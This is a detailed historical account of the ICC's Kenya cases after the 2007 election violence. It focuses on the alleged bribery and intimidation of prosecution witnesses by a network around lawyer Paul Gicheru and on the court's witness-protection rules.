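# Witness intimidation and the collapse of the International Criminal Court's Kenya cases

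## The 2007–08 violence, the court and its Kenya cases

The International Criminal Court (ICC) is a permanent court in The Hague that tries individuals for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression. In December 2010 its prosecutor named six prominent Kenyans as suspects in the violence that followed Kenya's 2007 presidential election. Two of them, Uhuru Kenyatta and William Ruto, became president and deputy president while their cases were still open. The prosecutor withdrew the charges against Kenyatta in December 2014, and in April 2016 judges ended the trial of Ruto and the radio broadcaster Joshua arap Sang without a verdict. By then several witnesses had withdrawn or disowned what they had told investigators, amid reports of bribes and threats. No court has convicted anyone of tampering with the witnesses, and nobody showed at trial that Ruto or Sang was involved.

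If states ever create an international inspectorate for artificial intelligence, it will probably rely on insiders much as the court did, so the Kenya cases are of some interest to people who have never followed the court.

### The election and the violence

In Kenya's presidential election on 27 December 2007, the incumbent, Mwai Kibaki of the Party of National Unity (PNU), faced Raila Odinga of the Orange Democratic Movement (ODM). Odinga had led the opinion polls and, until the final hours, the count. On 30 December the head of the Electoral Commission declared Kibaki the winner, and Kibaki took the oath in a hurried ceremony that evening. Many Kenyans believed officials had rigged the result.

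Party loyalty and the attacks both largely followed ethnic lines. In the Rift Valley, Kalenjin groups on Odinga's side attacked the Kikuyu, Kibaki's community, and others they took for PNU voters. *Philip Waki's ticking bombshell* (Rice, 2008) described the aftermath of the most notorious attack, in which a Kalenjin gang burned at least seventeen Kikuyu women and children alive in a church in Eldoret. Kikuyu gangs then took revenge in the towns of Nakuru and Naivasha, mostly on Luo and Kalenjin residents who had nothing to do with the earlier raids. These gangs included the Mungiki, a criminal organisation important to the Kenyatta case. The police also shot dead some 400 people.

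Counts of the victims differ. The official inquiry reported 1,133 dead and about 350,000 displaced, while Human Rights Watch's *Kenya ICC Judges OK Election Violence Trials* (2012) put the displaced at 650,000 or more. In the Ruto trial, the prosecution and the defence agreed on about 1,000 dead and over 300,000 displaced, figures that Judge Robert Fremr repeated in the ICC's *Decision on Defence Applications for Judgments of Acquittal* (2016). Both sides accepted that the violence had happened but disputed who, if anyone, had organised it.

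### The Waki Commission and the sealed envelope

Kofi Annan, the former UN Secretary-General, led the mediation that stopped the fighting. At the end of February 2008 Kibaki and Odinga agreed to share power, with Odinga as prime minister. The settlement led to a commission of inquiry chaired by Philip Waki, a judge of Kenya's Court of Appeal. Its other members were a former police commander from New Zealand and a Congolese human rights lawyer.

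The commissioners took testimony from 156 witnesses and written statements from 144 more. According to *Kriegler and Waki Reports on 2007 Elections*, a published summary of two official inquiries, the commissioners concluded that the first violence in the Rift Valley was spontaneous, but that politicians and businessmen later enlisted gangs and planned attacks. The evidence of planning included warnings to some victims, large groups of attackers from outside the area, and the use of petrol and weapons that someone must have bought, hidden and transported. This finding was essential for a prosecutor, who could not charge anyone with organising a spontaneous riot.

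Witnesses already had reason to be careful. Oyieke's *Public hearings and secret envelopes*, which draws on interviews with people who worked for the Waki commission, describes an earlier Kenyan inquiry into ethnic clashes. One witness accused the then president, Daniel arap Moi, and later died in circumstances that some people linked to the testimony. Kenya had no witness protection programme in 2008, so the Waki commissioners heard some of their most sensitive information in late-night, off-the-record meetings that many of their staff knew nothing about.

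Waki gave Annan the names of the main suspects in a sealed envelope instead of publishing them. He withheld them so that nobody could sabotage the evidence, JURIST's *Kenya election violence commission urges creation of international tribunal* (2008) reported. The envelope held ten names, according to the US Embassy Nairobi's *Post-Election Violence Commission Releases Report* (2008), a diplomatic cable written days later. The commissioners thought Kenya's courts could deal with ordinary attackers but were neither able nor willing to hold powerful people to account. They proposed a special tribunal inside Kenya with a majority of foreign judges, its own investigators and the means to protect witnesses. If Kenya failed to create the tribunal, or if someone subverted it, Annan was to send the envelope to the ICC.

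Kenya failed to create the tribunal. Rice reported that Ruto, then agriculture minister, was among the Rift Valley politicians who threatened in late 2008 to leave Odinga's party if Odinga backed Waki's proposals. In February 2009 parliament voted down the bill that would have allowed for the tribunal, and the slogan "Don't be vague, ask for The Hague!" caught on. Oyieke notes that Ruto also said that month that the envelope should go to the ICC. Annan sent it there in July 2009, after further attempts to set up a tribunal had failed. Four years after the violence, Human Rights Watch found that the government had secured prosecutions in Kenya's ordinary courts for only a handful of the killings.

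### How the court works

Kenya joined the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the ICC, in 2005. The court can try crimes committed on a member state's territory or by a member's nationals. It is a court of last resort, so it must leave a case alone if a state is genuinely investigating or prosecuting it. Kenya's government invoked this rule in March 2011 and promised prosecutions at home. The judges found no Kenyan proceedings against the suspects and kept the cases.

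Several parts of the institution come up again and again in the Kenyan story:

- The Office of the Prosecutor investigates and brings charges. Luis Moreno Ocampo ran it until June 2012, and Fatou Bensouda after him.
- Pre-trial judges decide whether an investigation may open, in cases where the prosecutor needs permission, and whether the evidence is strong enough for a trial. A different panel of judges then hears the trial, and an Appeals Chamber reviews both.
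- The Registry runs the court's administration. Its Victims and Witnesses Unit, which is separate from the prosecution, protects and supports witnesses.
- The Assembly of States Parties, made up of the member states, funds the court, elects its judges and receives findings that a state has failed to cooperate.

The standard of proof rises as a case proceeds. To open an investigation, the prosecutor needs a "reasonable basis" to believe that crimes within the court's jurisdiction took place. A summons requires reasonable grounds to believe that a particular person committed them. The confirmation of charges hearing, which decides whether there will be a trial, requires "substantial grounds to believe" that the person did so. A conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

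The kind of evidence also changes. At confirmation the prosecutor may rely on written statements and summaries without calling witnesses, but at trial witnesses normally have to testify in person, where the defence can question them. A case can therefore pass confirmation on written statements and then fail at trial because the witnesses change their accounts or do not come to court.

The ICC has no police force, so it relies on states to make arrests, search offices and seize bank records. Member states have a legal duty to help. If one does not, the judges can formally find it non-compliant and refer the matter to the Assembly of States Parties or, in some cases, the UN Security Council. This remedy is diplomatic and often slow. When Bensouda gave up the Kenyatta case, she explained that crucial evidence existed only in Kenya and that her office could get it only with the government's help,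 according to *ICC Prosecutor's withdrawal of charges against Kenyatta, a blow to victims*, by REDRESS, a London organisation that works for survivors of torture.

### Six suspects, two cases

Most of the court's early investigations began with a request from a state or the UN Security Council. In Kenya, the prosecutor for the first time used his power to open an investigation on his own initiative (African Arguments, *Will The ICC Give Ocampo the Benefit of the Doubt in Kenya?*, 2010). He needed the pre-trial judges' permission, which he sought in November 2009 and received on 31 March 2010 by two votes to one.

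The dissenter, Judge Hans-Peter Kaul, objected to classifying the violence as crimes against humanity. Under the Rome Statute, an attack on civilians amounts to a crime against humanity only if it follows from the policy of a state or an organisation. According to the ICC (2010), Kaul read "organisation" to mean something resembling a state, and he saw no such body behind the Kenyan violence. His colleagues disagreed, but the prosecution still had to prove from the start that there was an organised structure, as well as proving the killings.

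The European Union's delegation was already voicing concern about continued harassment and intimidation of potential witnesses when the judges authorised the investigation, before anyone had been charged, according to the Nation's *ICC authorises investigation into Kenya chaos*.

In December 2010 Ocampo asked for summonses against six people in two cases, one for each side of the violence. The first case concerned attacks on supposed PNU supporters. Its suspects were Ruto, his fellow ODM politician Henry Kosgey, and Sang, who presented a show on the Kalenjin-language station Kass FM. The second concerned attacks on supposed ODM supporters. Its suspects were Kenyatta; Francis Muthaura, the head of the civil service; and Mohammed Hussein Ali, the former police chief. The judges issued the summonses on 8 March 2011, and all six appeared voluntarily the next month. They remained free on conditions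 that included not inciting violence.

On 23 January 2012 the pre-trial judges sent four of the six to trial, again with Kaul dissenting. Presiding Judge Ekaterina Trendafilova set out the accusations in the ICC's *Summary of decision in the two Kenya cases* (2012):

- **Ruto** faced charges of murder, deportation or forcible transfer, and persecution, over attacks in and around Turbo, Eldoret, Kapsabet and Nandi Hills from the end of December 2007 through January 2008. The victims were mainly Kikuyu, Kamba and Kisii. The prosecution treated him as an "indirect co-perpetrator", someone who commits a crime jointly with others by using people under their control.
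- **Sang** faced the same three charges in a lesser role, as a contributor to the crimes. He had allegedly used his radio show to stir up hatred, announce meetings and broadcast false reports of murders, according to the Coalition for the ICC's *William Ruto and Joshua Sang*, a profile by a network of civil society groups.
- **Kenyatta** faced five charges: murder, deportation or forcible transfer, rape, other inhumane acts, and persecution. They concerned attacks on Luo, Luhya and Kalenjin residents of Nakuru and Naivasha between 24 and 28 January 2008. The prosecution alleged that he and Muthaura had gained control of the Mungiki and directed its members to commit the crimes.

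All of them denied the accusations, and Trendafilova stressed that the presumption of innocence remained intact.

The two suspects who went free at this stage were Ali and Kosgey. The judges found too little evidence that the Kenyan police had taken part in the Nakuru and Naivasha attacks, and Ali was alleged to have acted only through the police. The case against Kosgey failed partly because of anonymity and redaction, which are ordinary ways of protecting witnesses. The prosecutor had relied on one anonymous witness without enough corroboration. The prosecution had also blacked out the dates of meetings that Kosgey had supposedly attended, and the judges held that this damaged his ability to defend himself.

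The prosecution had to prove a chain of planning and command, because none of the men heading to trial was accused of killing anyone himself. It alleged that Ruto headed a "Network", with politicians, businessmen and elders below him, then youth leaders, and then the young men who carried out the attacks. Much of the planning had allegedly taken place at three meetings at his house in Sugoi. The obvious witnesses to those meetings were the people who had attended, and few of them can have been willing to testify. The prosecution would often have to ask the Kenyan authorities for phone and bank records that might support or contradict the witnesses' accounts.

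### The 2013 election

Kenyatta and Ruto both intended to run for president when the judges confirmed the charges. Kenyatta had promised to stay in the race whatever the court decided, and Ruto told reporters, "I am firmly in the race" (*Kenyan President Orders Advisory Committee After ICC Ruling*, 2012). George Kegoro, the Waki Commission's former secretary, called for both men to be suspended from their posts. Kenyatta gave up the finance ministry but remained deputy prime minister. Nothing in the Rome Statute stops an accused person from standing for office, and neither man was in detention.

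Kenyatta and Ruto ran on one ticket, with Kenyatta for president and Ruto as his deputy, although prosecutors accused each of organising attacks on the other's supporters. The alliance combined the votes of the Kikuyu and Kalenjin, the two communities at the centre of the Rift Valley fighting, against Odinga. The two candidates also shared a grievance over the charges and campaigned against the court as foreign interference. Kenyatta won in March 2013 with just over half the vote. He and Ruto took office on 9 April, five months before Ruto's trial opened.

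The election changed little legally, because the Rome Statute gives heads of state no immunity and Kenya still had to cooperate. In practice, the prosecution now needed records, access and security from a government led by two of the accused. Carla Ferstman, then director of REDRESS, called it "aspirational" to expect evidence against a president from his own government, and urged prosecutors to search as widely as they could. That seems right, though the election only worsened an existing problem. When the investigation began, Kenyatta was already deputy prime minister and Muthaura was the country's most senior civil servant.

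The new government also campaigned diplomatically to have the cases dropped. It failed, but in November 2013 it persuaded the Assembly of States Parties to let accused people with "extraordinary public duties at the highest national level" ask to miss parts of their trials, according to the Coalition for the ICC's *Uhuru Kenyatta*. In October 2014 Kenyatta became the first serving president to appear before the court, when he went to The Hague for a hearing about his government's cooperation.

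### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2007 | Disputed election; violence begins |
| February 2008 | Kibaki and Odinga agree to share power |
| October 2008 | Waki Commission delivers its report |
| July 2009 | Annan sends the sealed names to the ICC |
| 31 March 2010 | Judges authorise an investigation |
| 8 March 2011 | Judges summon six suspects |
| 23 January 2012 | Judges send four of the six to trial |
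| March 2013 | Kenyatta and Ruto win the election; prosecutor drops the Muthaura case |
| 10 September 2013 | Trial of Ruto and Sang opens |
| October 2013 | ICC makes public its first warrant for alleged witness tampering in Kenya |
| 5 December 2014 | Prosecutor withdraws the charges against Kenyatta |
| September 2015 | ICC makes public two more tampering warrants |
| 5 April 2016 | Judges end the Ruto and Sang trial without an acquittal |
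| August 2022 | Ruto wins the presidency |
| October 2022 | The only tampering trial ends without a verdict after the accused dies |
| November 2023 | Prosecution closes its Kenya investigation |

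## How prosecution witnesses were found, paid and threatened

Anyone who wanted the case against Ruto and Sang to fail could concentrate on the few people who could describe the planning meetings and ignore the thousands of victims. Prosecutors believe that a group around Paul Gicheru, a lawyer in Eldoret, tried to influence these witnesses from about April 2013, mostly with money.

Most public knowledge of the scheme comes from the case against Gicheru. The ICC Office of the Prosecutor's *Document Containing the Charges* (2021) sets out the allegations, and the Office's *Prosecution's written submissions on the confirmation of charges* (2021) summarises the evidence. In the International Criminal Court's *Decision on the confirmation of charges against Paul Gicheru* (2021), Judge Reine Alapini-Gansou found most of the allegations strong enough for trial, but she relied on written submissions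 alone and needed only "substantial grounds to believe" them. Gicheru pleaded not guilty and died before a verdict, so the allegations remain unproven, though a good deal of evidence supports them.

### The people allegedly involved

The ICC Office of the Prosecutor described a network with four "managers" at the top: Gicheru; the head of an insurance company in which Ruto reportedly held shares; the chairman of a local development fund, whom Ruto had appointed; and a political ally of Ruto's who entered parliament in 2013. The managers allegedly chose which witnesses to target, agreed the prices and found the money. Gicheru told two witnesses that he and Ruto were friends who had attended the same school.

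The scheme probably could not have worked without the intermediaries, who ranked below the managers. Investigators from The Hague cannot easily go to a Rift Valley town and ask who attended a secret meeting, so they often rely on local people to find and introduce witnesses, and those people then know who the witnesses are. Walter Barasa, a journalist from Eldoret, had been one of the prosecution's intermediaries. Meshack Yebei, a human rights worker, had introduced a witness to the prosecution and given it a statement himself. Philip Bett, who also worked for a human rights group, had at first supplied information about attempts to interfere with witnesses. Prosecutors allege that the scheme's members then bribed him too, and that he started working for them.

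The remaining recruits were witnesses who had already taken money. Prosecutors listed five, all of whom allegedly then approached other witnesses.

Alapini-Gansou accepted this general account but included fewer people in the group. She found grounds to believe that at least six people shared a common plan: Gicheru and two of the other managers, along with Bett, Yebei and Barasa. She left out the five recruited witnesses because their part was occasional and limited, and most of them approached only one person, once.

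Prosecutors also alleged that the scheme ran for Ruto's benefit and in coordination with him. The published evidence for this is mostly what Gicheru and the intermediaries reportedly told witnesses about who had sent them, and people offering bribes have a reason to claim a powerful backer. The judge noted that the managers were close to Ruto but did not name him as a member of the plan. Prosecutors never charged Ruto with tampering, and the judges in his own trial found no evidence that he or Sang had ordered it.

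### From a name to an affidavit

The methods seem to have changed over time. According to the ICC Office of the Prosecutor, pressure on suspected witnesses early in the investigation came largely from members of the Kalenjin community and prominent elders. The court then moved many witnesses away from home, especially those who could link the accused to the violence. Elders could no longer visit them at home, which made direct threats harder but may have made bribery more useful. Gicheru and his associates allegedly took over, using people who could still find the witnesses and money to tempt them back.

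The group needed a witness's name and location to reach them. Gicheru repeatedly asked the people he was paying, or trying to pay, whether they knew of other witnesses. In late April 2013 he allegedly offered 2 million Kenyan shillings (about €18,000) for a detail about one witness, P-0613, that the public documents leave out. The judge inferred that he was trying to locate her. Several witnesses were offered less than that to withdraw.

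The first contact came, where possible, from somebody the witness already knew. An old friend might phone or visit, mention that money was available and suggest a meeting. Between April and September 2013, four fellow witnesses and several other people tried to persuade P-0613, sometimes in pairs. They were probably competing for a reward for bringing her in, as another witness said he had been promised extra money for finding people.

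The intermediaries could mention a figure, but Gicheru allegedly settled the terms in person. One witness told P-0613 that her price would depend on her "level in society". The agreement would be verbal and the payment in cash, which she must not put in a bank because investigators could trace it. The ICC Office of the Prosecutor listed other precautions, including being careful on the telephone, paying through third persons and trying to keep Ruto's lead lawyer from finding out.

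Payment came in instalments. This saved money, because the later instalments often never arrived, and it kept witnesses coming back. P-0341, who was in contact with Gicheru for about a year, said that Gicheru had him call almost every day in the spring of 2013. For weeks he received nothing. Gicheru would say that the day's money had gone to other witnesses and tell him to try again the next day. P-0341 thought the real purpose of the calls was to check on his movements and make sure he was still on Gicheru's side.

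Witnesses who accepted bribes may have acted out of fear rather than greed, and it is hard to tell which from outside. P-0516, who took at least 500,000 shillings, said that he and P-0397 could not refuse, because "these people might come after" them. Gicheru allegedly told P-0274 that he would "be safe" if he accepted, which is a threat as well as an offer.

Finally, Gicheru allegedly arranged for lawyers to draw up affidavits in which witnesses withdrew from the ICC case or disowned what they had told investigators. P-0800 signed the last page of one without reading the whole document. He said he had feared the consequences of refusing to sign. He signed another without reading it at all. P-0341 signed one and did not get a copy. The affidavits made the witnesses' changes of mind look like ordinary legal matters, and the prosecution received a letter from a lawyer instead of an explanation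 from the witness.

Some witnesses allegedly had to do more than withdraw. In court in September 2014, P-0604 disowned his earlier evidence. The next month he told investigators that his court testimony was false and that Gicheru and another lawyer had coached him. Others accused prosecution staff of inventing their statements or paying for them.

### Witness P-0397

The International Criminal Court described the case of P-0397 in particular detail. In 2012 he told investigators that Ruto and other members of Odinga's party had incited violence against Kikuyu people and others outside the party at meetings before the 2007 election. Losing such a witness would be especially damaging to the prosecution.

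On about 20 April 2013, a visitor told P-0397 that a group working for Ruto was identifying ICC witnesses and offering them money to withdraw. Six days later, P-0397 went to meet Gicheru. When they spoke privately, P-0397 confirmed that he was a witness, and Gicheru asked him to withdraw, identify other witnesses and name his price.

P-0397 asked for 10 million shillings, about €90,500. Another man joined the meeting, and Gicheru said he had to consult this man about payments to witnesses. They bargained and agreed on 5 million shillings, about €45,000, in cash instalments. The two men refused a further request from P-0397. Gicheru gave P-0397 a business card, which P-0397 later handed to investigators.

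The money came quickly at first:

- On about 27 April Gicheru paid him 600,000 shillings. P-0397 kept 100,000 and put the rest in the bank. Gicheru had warned him against this, but he was afraid of being robbed.
- On about 30 April Gicheru paid him another 400,000, which also went into the bank.

This made 1 million shillings, or about €9,000. The other 4 million never came.

On 9 May Gicheru introduced P-0397 to a lawyer, who prepared an affidavit in which P-0397 declared that he no longer intended to testify against anyone at the ICC. On 14 May, less than four weeks after the first visit, the prosecution told the trial judges that it had lost him.

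By then P-0397 was also working for the group. At a meeting that spring, Gicheru asked whether he knew other ICC witnesses and sent him to find P-0516. P-0397 found P-0516, told him there was money to be had and took him to Gicheru. P-0397 expected to be paid for the introduction but did not get that money either, and when he raised it, Gicheru avoided the subject. P-0341 later recalled hearing P-0397 and P-0516 complain that they had received less than promised and say they were thinking of going back to the ICC.

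On 7 December 2013 Gicheru accused P-0397 of still being in touch with the court and of trying to get Gicheru arrested. A second man had to calm Gicheru down. P-0397 left believing that somebody might kill him. In January 2014 he contacted the prosecution, which interviewed him over two days. Investigators were due to see him again on 10 March, but the prosecution was never able to call him to testify. The public version of the judge's decision omits the reason.

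Gicheru's lawyers argued that the affidavit and the investigators' reports did not show that he had corrupted P-0397, and they offered another explanation for the bank deposits. The judge preferred P-0397's account, which she found consistent, and noted that P-0516 and others partly backed it up. The bank records give it some support because they show that a man of modest means deposited large amounts of cash at about the right time, but they don't show who gave it to him. Prosecutors also had recordings of later conversations in which, they argued, Gicheru and Yebei did not deny P-0397's version as innocent men would have. This evidence seems weaker to me than it did to the prosecution, because someone who suspects that a caller is recording may have other reasons to say little.

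The payments that the judge attributed to the group in the cases of P-0397, P-0516 and P-0341 come to at least 3.5 million shillings, roughly €32,000, which was a small amount for wealthy people to spend on damaging an international trial. To illustrate the scale, if all eight witnesses in Gicheru's charges had agreed to P-0397's price of 5 million shillings and received it in full, the total would have been 40 million shillings, or about €362,000. If each had received the 1 million shillings that P-0397 actually got, the total would have been 8 million, or about €72,000. The real total was probably lower than the first estimate, because most witnesses received much smaller offers.

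### The other seven witnesses

| Witness | Reported offer, in shillings | Payment the judge found | What the witness did |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-0397 | 5 million | 1 million | Withdrew and never testified |
| P-0516 | 800,000 | At least 500,000 | Disowned his statement in court, September 2014 |
| P-0495 | 2.2 or 2.5 million, by his own account | No amount established | Disowned his statement in court, September 2014 |
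| P-0800 | 1.5 to 2 million | No amount established | Withdrew, came back and testified, November 2014 |
| P-0613 | Open to negotiation | None | Reported the approaches and testified, June 2014 |
| P-0536 | 1.4 million, later 1.6 million | None | Reported the approaches and testified, September 2013 |
| P-0341 | 5 million, a car, a farm and a plot | About 2 million | Agreed to stay away from ICC meetings |
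| P-0274 | 1 million | Travel money | Reported the offer to ICC staff |

P-0516 came to court only because the judges summoned him. He testified that his original statement was false, that he did not know Gicheru and that nobody had offered him money. He later met investigators again and, by his own admission, lied to them at first, then described four or five meetings with Gicheru. Alapini-Gansou relied only on parts of his account, mainly those that P-0397 and others supported.

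P-0495 told the trial judges that an investigator had prepared his statement for him, that the prosecution had offered him incentives to sign it, and that it had scripted a recorded telephone call he took part in. Even Ruto's defence team said it did not believe this about the prosecution's staff. Alapini-Gansou did not believe it either, and relied instead on what P-0495 had said to P-0613 and P-0800 before he testified.

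A witness who returned to the prosecution could still be of little use to it, as P-0800 was. He had met Gicheru in Nairobi and come away with the impression that the money was for being "loyal to these people". Gicheru then gave him travel money and sent him to find P-0495. P-0800 resumed contact with the court in early 2014 and testified that November, speaking openly about the bribery. But he had now admitted helping to corrupt other witnesses, and Judge Fremr cited this as one reason for not relying on P-0800's account of the violence.

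The approaches to P-0613 and P-0536 failed because both women reported them to the prosecution, which also led to the best evidence in the case. On 13 September 2013, P-0495 met P-0613 and urged her to withdraw and return to Kenya. He told her that Gicheru had "all the authority" and that she would get government protection if she changed sides. The meeting was recorded and photographed. The ICC Office of the Prosecutor pointed out that Gicheru's lawyers had produced no evidence to explain why intermediaries offering a bribe would falsely claim to be acting for him. This is a fair point, but P-0613 never met or spoke to Gicheru, and everything she knew of his role came from other people.

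An intermediary telephoned P-0536 regularly for several months. He once raised his offer from 1.4 to 1.6 million shillings without her asking, and said the money would help her start a new life. When she asked how she could trust the lawyer they had discussed, he named Gicheru and praised him as a gentleman. She asked why Gicheru did not come to fetch her himself, and the caller said nobody needed to know he was the one doing the job. The judge did not find that Gicheru had dealt with P-0536 directly, but confirmed this charge because members of a common plan can be held responsible for each other's acts.

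The last two men were not on the prosecution's trial list as the others were, but the offence of corruptly influencing a witness also covers people who merely seem to have relevant information. P-0341 told Gicheru that he was only a victim of the violence, and the defence later argued that he knew nothing harmful to Ruto. The judge replied that P-0341's contact with the court could have been enough to interest the group. Gicheru allegedly asked P-0341 to announce his withdrawal to the press and, later in 2013, to become a witness for Ruto.

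P-0274 had been attacked during the violence as a supporter of Kibaki's party. He received threats after the names of the suspects became public, and again after the 2013 election. Late that year Gicheru allegedly offered him 500,000 shillings immediately and another 500,000 later, and told him they had to reach everyone involved because "the boss" wanted "no stone left unturned". P-0274 reported the meeting to an ICC staff member. When someone called to arrange another meeting, he switched off his phone, and when he turned it back on he found a new threat.

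These last two accounts are the least secure. The judge accepted both without independent confirmation of the central events, although P-0341 had bank records. P-0274 also said that P-0341 had taken him to Gicheru, which P-0341 denied. Prosecutors admitted that one version had to be wrong and that they could not yet tell which.

### Pressure that needed no bribe

The ICC Office of the Prosecutor dated organised efforts to identify witnesses in both Kenya cases to the start of its investigation in 2009, and did not attribute all the interference to Gicheru's group. People called suspected witnesses traitors in public and in the media, especially in the Rift Valley. Supporters of the accused also spread the claim that witnesses were lying in return for money and a comfortable life abroad. Witnesses did receive expenses and help with relocation, but prosecutors replied that the payments covered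 only necessary costs and that life under protection was far from easy.

The trial's first witness was P-0536, the woman who had spent months fending off telephone calls. She began testifying in September 2013 from behind a curtain, with her face and voice disguised for the public broadcast. Within hours, people were posting what they said was her name on blogs and social media. The presiding judge, Chile Eboe-Osuji, warned that revealing a protected witness's identity could be an offence. P-0536 finished her testimony. Whether or not the guesses were correct, other witnesses waiting to testify could see that a curtain and a pseudonym might not keep their own names private, and anyone wrongly identified was now in danger too.

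Witnesses could also be pressured through their families. The court could move a witness to another country much more easily than it could move the parents, cousins and neighbours who stayed behind. A witness who felt safe might still withdraw to protect them.

Kenya's government also campaigned against the cases. On 5 September 2013, five days before the trial opened, the National Assembly voted to leave the Rome Statute. Kenya also complained to the African Union, which declared in October that no sitting head of state should have to appear before an international court. In November the UN Security Council rejected a request to suspend the cases for a year. In his separate reasons for ending the trial, Eboe-Osuji treated this campaign as political intimidation of witnesses, alongside the bribery and threats.

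His argument is plausible. A witness in the Rift Valley did not have to follow the diplomacy to understand that the president, the deputy president and most of parliament wanted the case to end. The same government controlled the police whom a frightened witness would have to call. It is much harder to show that the campaign caused any particular person to withdraw. Governments may lawfully criticise a court and lobby against it, and a speech, unlike a bank payment, leaves no record linking it to a witness. The campaign probably mattered most alongside the private approaches, since it made an intermediary's claim to speak for powerful people easier to believe.

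### The death of Meshack Yebei

Yebei disappeared near Eldoret at the end of December 2014. His family at first thought a body found in western Kenya was his, but DNA tests ruled this out. Further tests identified a body found in the Tsavo area, on the other side of the country, as his. No court has established who killed him.

Ruto's lead lawyer, Karim Khan, called him a critical witness for the defence. The prosecution said that he was not one of its witnesses and that it had evidence he was deeply involved in the scheme to corrupt prosecution witnesses.

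Both descriptions could be true, because Yebei had been on more than one side. The ICC Office of the Prosecutor said he had given it a statement, and in 2013 it asked the judges to add him to its list of trial witnesses. They refused after the prosecution reported information about his alleged part in witness interference. Prosecutors later requested arrest warrants for Yebei, Gicheru and Bett. Yebei died before he could answer the accusation, and prosecutors dropped the request for Yebei's warrant once his death was confirmed.

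The ICC Office of the Prosecutor wrote in a brief that the activities of Gicheru's group led, at least indirectly, to the disappearance and presumed death of a vital prosecution witness. The public version does not identify the witness, and there is no good reason to assume it was Yebei.

### How many witnesses the prosecution lost

Published totals for lost witnesses measure different things. Five witnesses were already unwilling to testify when the trial opened in September 2013. The number who had withdrawn or dropped out of contact later reached nine. Eight never appeared in court. In April 2016, after the judges ended the case, Bensouda gave the highest total, saying that 17 people had agreed to testify and then stopped cooperating.

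Five of the eight people in Gicheru's charges testified, so this group is different from the eight who never appeared. P-0536, P-0613 and P-0800 gave evidence for the prosecution, while P-0495 and P-0516 testified under a summons and disowned their statements. Bensouda's figure is probably higher partly because a person can stop cooperating and still testify.

Counting only the witnesses who failed to appear therefore understates the damage, because P-0516 sat in court for days and the prosecution had still lost his evidence. Nobody has publicly established why each of the 17 witnesses was lost, so it would be a mistake to blame Gicheru's group for all of them. Prosecutors attributed the loss of "at least four vital" witnesses directly to the group: P-0397, P-0495, P-0516 and P-0800. Some of the others may have left because of bribes from elsewhere, threats, worry about their families or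 exhaustion after years of waiting.

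## What the court could do to protect its witnesses

Most of the ICC's protective measures hide a witness from strangers. According to the prosecution, the people who approached witnesses in the Rift Valley were mostly old friends and fellow witnesses offering money. The court had few measures to counter this. It also struggled to use the measures it did have, because its departments disagreed about who should use them and few states would take in a witness who had to leave home.

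### Who is responsible

Article 68(1) of the Rome Statute requires the whole court to protect the safety, well-being, dignity and privacy of witnesses. The prosecutor must take protective measures during investigations and trials, and Article 54(3)(f) allows the prosecutor to take, or ask others to take, any steps needed to protect a person. Judges order any measure that affects the proceedings. Under Article 43(6), the Victims and Witnesses Unit "shall provide" protection and security arrangements, in consultation with the prosecution.

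Under Article 68(4), though, the same unit only "may advise". *Witness Protection Measures at the International Criminal Court* (Eikel, 2012) traces the contradiction to the 1998 Rome conference, where delegates rewrote the two articles separately. On 7 July the chairman of the main committee asked the drafters to make them consistent, but they never did. Eikel worked for the Office of the Prosecutor and tends to take its side on questions about its powers, but the two texts do conflict, and the court spent much of 2008 arguing over the consequences.

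The duty to protect also covers people who are not witnesses. In 2008 appeals judges extended it to anyone the prosecutor's investigation puts at risk, and the court accepts that this includes intermediaries. Eikel found that, in practice, protecting an intermediary seemed to mean little more than blacking out the person's name in documents. That did not address the main danger in Kenya, which was that some intermediaries knew who the witnesses were and allegedly changed sides.

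| Measure | Who decides | What it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudonym | Judges | The public learning the name |
| Redaction or summary of a statement | Judges, usually at the prosecution's request | The defence identifying the witness too early |
| Delayed disclosure | Judges | The accused learning the name before protection is ready |
| Face and voice distortion | Trial judges | Viewers recognising the witness |
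| Closed hearing | Trial judges | The public hearing details that identify the witness |
| Emergency response | Victims and Witnesses Unit | An imminent attack |
| Move within the country or region | Victims and Witnesses Unit, working with the prosecution | A threat confined to one area |
| Relocation abroad | Registrar, if a state agrees | A serious and lasting threat |

### Hiding a name on paper

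The court can easily give a witness a pseudonym, such as P-0397. Its Rule 87 also allows judges to remove the witness's name from the public record and forbid the parties to pass it on. These measures hide the witness's identity from a journalist or a neighbour who reads the court's website, but they work less well against someone who recognises the story. If ten people attended a meeting and a witness describes it from the inside, the witness must be one of those ten.

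Redactions can also keep information from the defence, so judges are stricter about them. Rule 76 requires the prosecution to give the defence the names and statements of its trial witnesses early enough for the defence to prepare. Judges can allow exceptions under Rule 81(4). Before the trial starts, Article 68(5) also lets the prosecution hand over a summary instead of a statement if full disclosure would gravely endanger the witness or their family. In the case of Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader and the court's first defendant, the ICC appeals judges treated hiding identities as an exception that judges must weigh case by case.

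Getting redactions approved takes a lot of time. In the case of another Congolese militia leader, Germain Katanga, the prosecutor applied between September and November 2007 to redact the statements and interview notes of seven witnesses (ICC, 2008). The judges discussed the requests with the prosecutor and the Victims and Witnesses Unit in five closed hearings, without the defence. The appeals judgment came in May 2008, eight months after the first application.

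Secrecy also weakens the prosecution's evidence, because judges give less weight to an account that the defence cannot properly test. The case against Kosgey failed partly for this reason.

### Why the accused learns the name

An accused person has the right to question the witnesses against him, and under Article 68(1) no protective measure may undermine a fair trial. To question a witness properly, the defence needs the person's name so that it can find out whether they were really at the meeting, hold a grudge over land or politics, or have told somebody else a different story. Such checks mattered in the Kenya cases because P-0516 and P-0604 each gave completely opposite accounts at different times, so each must have given at least one false account.

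The court can permanently hide a witness's identity from the public, but it can usually hide it from the defence only until some time before the testimony. Ideally, the witness is already somewhere safe when the accused learns the name. In April 2009, the prosecution in the Katanga case made an application about disclosing the identities of two witnesses. The judges first asked the Victims and Witnesses Unit what arrangements it could make to protect them (ICC, 2009).

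Gicheru's group seems more likely to have got its names from the witnesses' own acquaintances than from the defence. Gicheru kept asking witnesses for other names, which he would hardly have needed to do if he had a complete list, and he allegedly hid the scheme from Ruto's lead lawyer. The timing is consistent with the defence being the source, since the group allegedly became active around April 2013, five months before the trial opened, when disclosure would normally be well under way.

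### In the courtroom

Rule 87 lets the judges disguise a witness's face and voice in the public broadcast, take testimony by video link, or close the hearing. They can do this at the request of either side, the witness or the Victims and Witnesses Unit, or on their own initiative. Rule 88 allows "special measures" to make testifying bearable for traumatised or vulnerable people. For instance, a psychologist or relative may sit with the witness, and the judges may restrain aggressive questioning.

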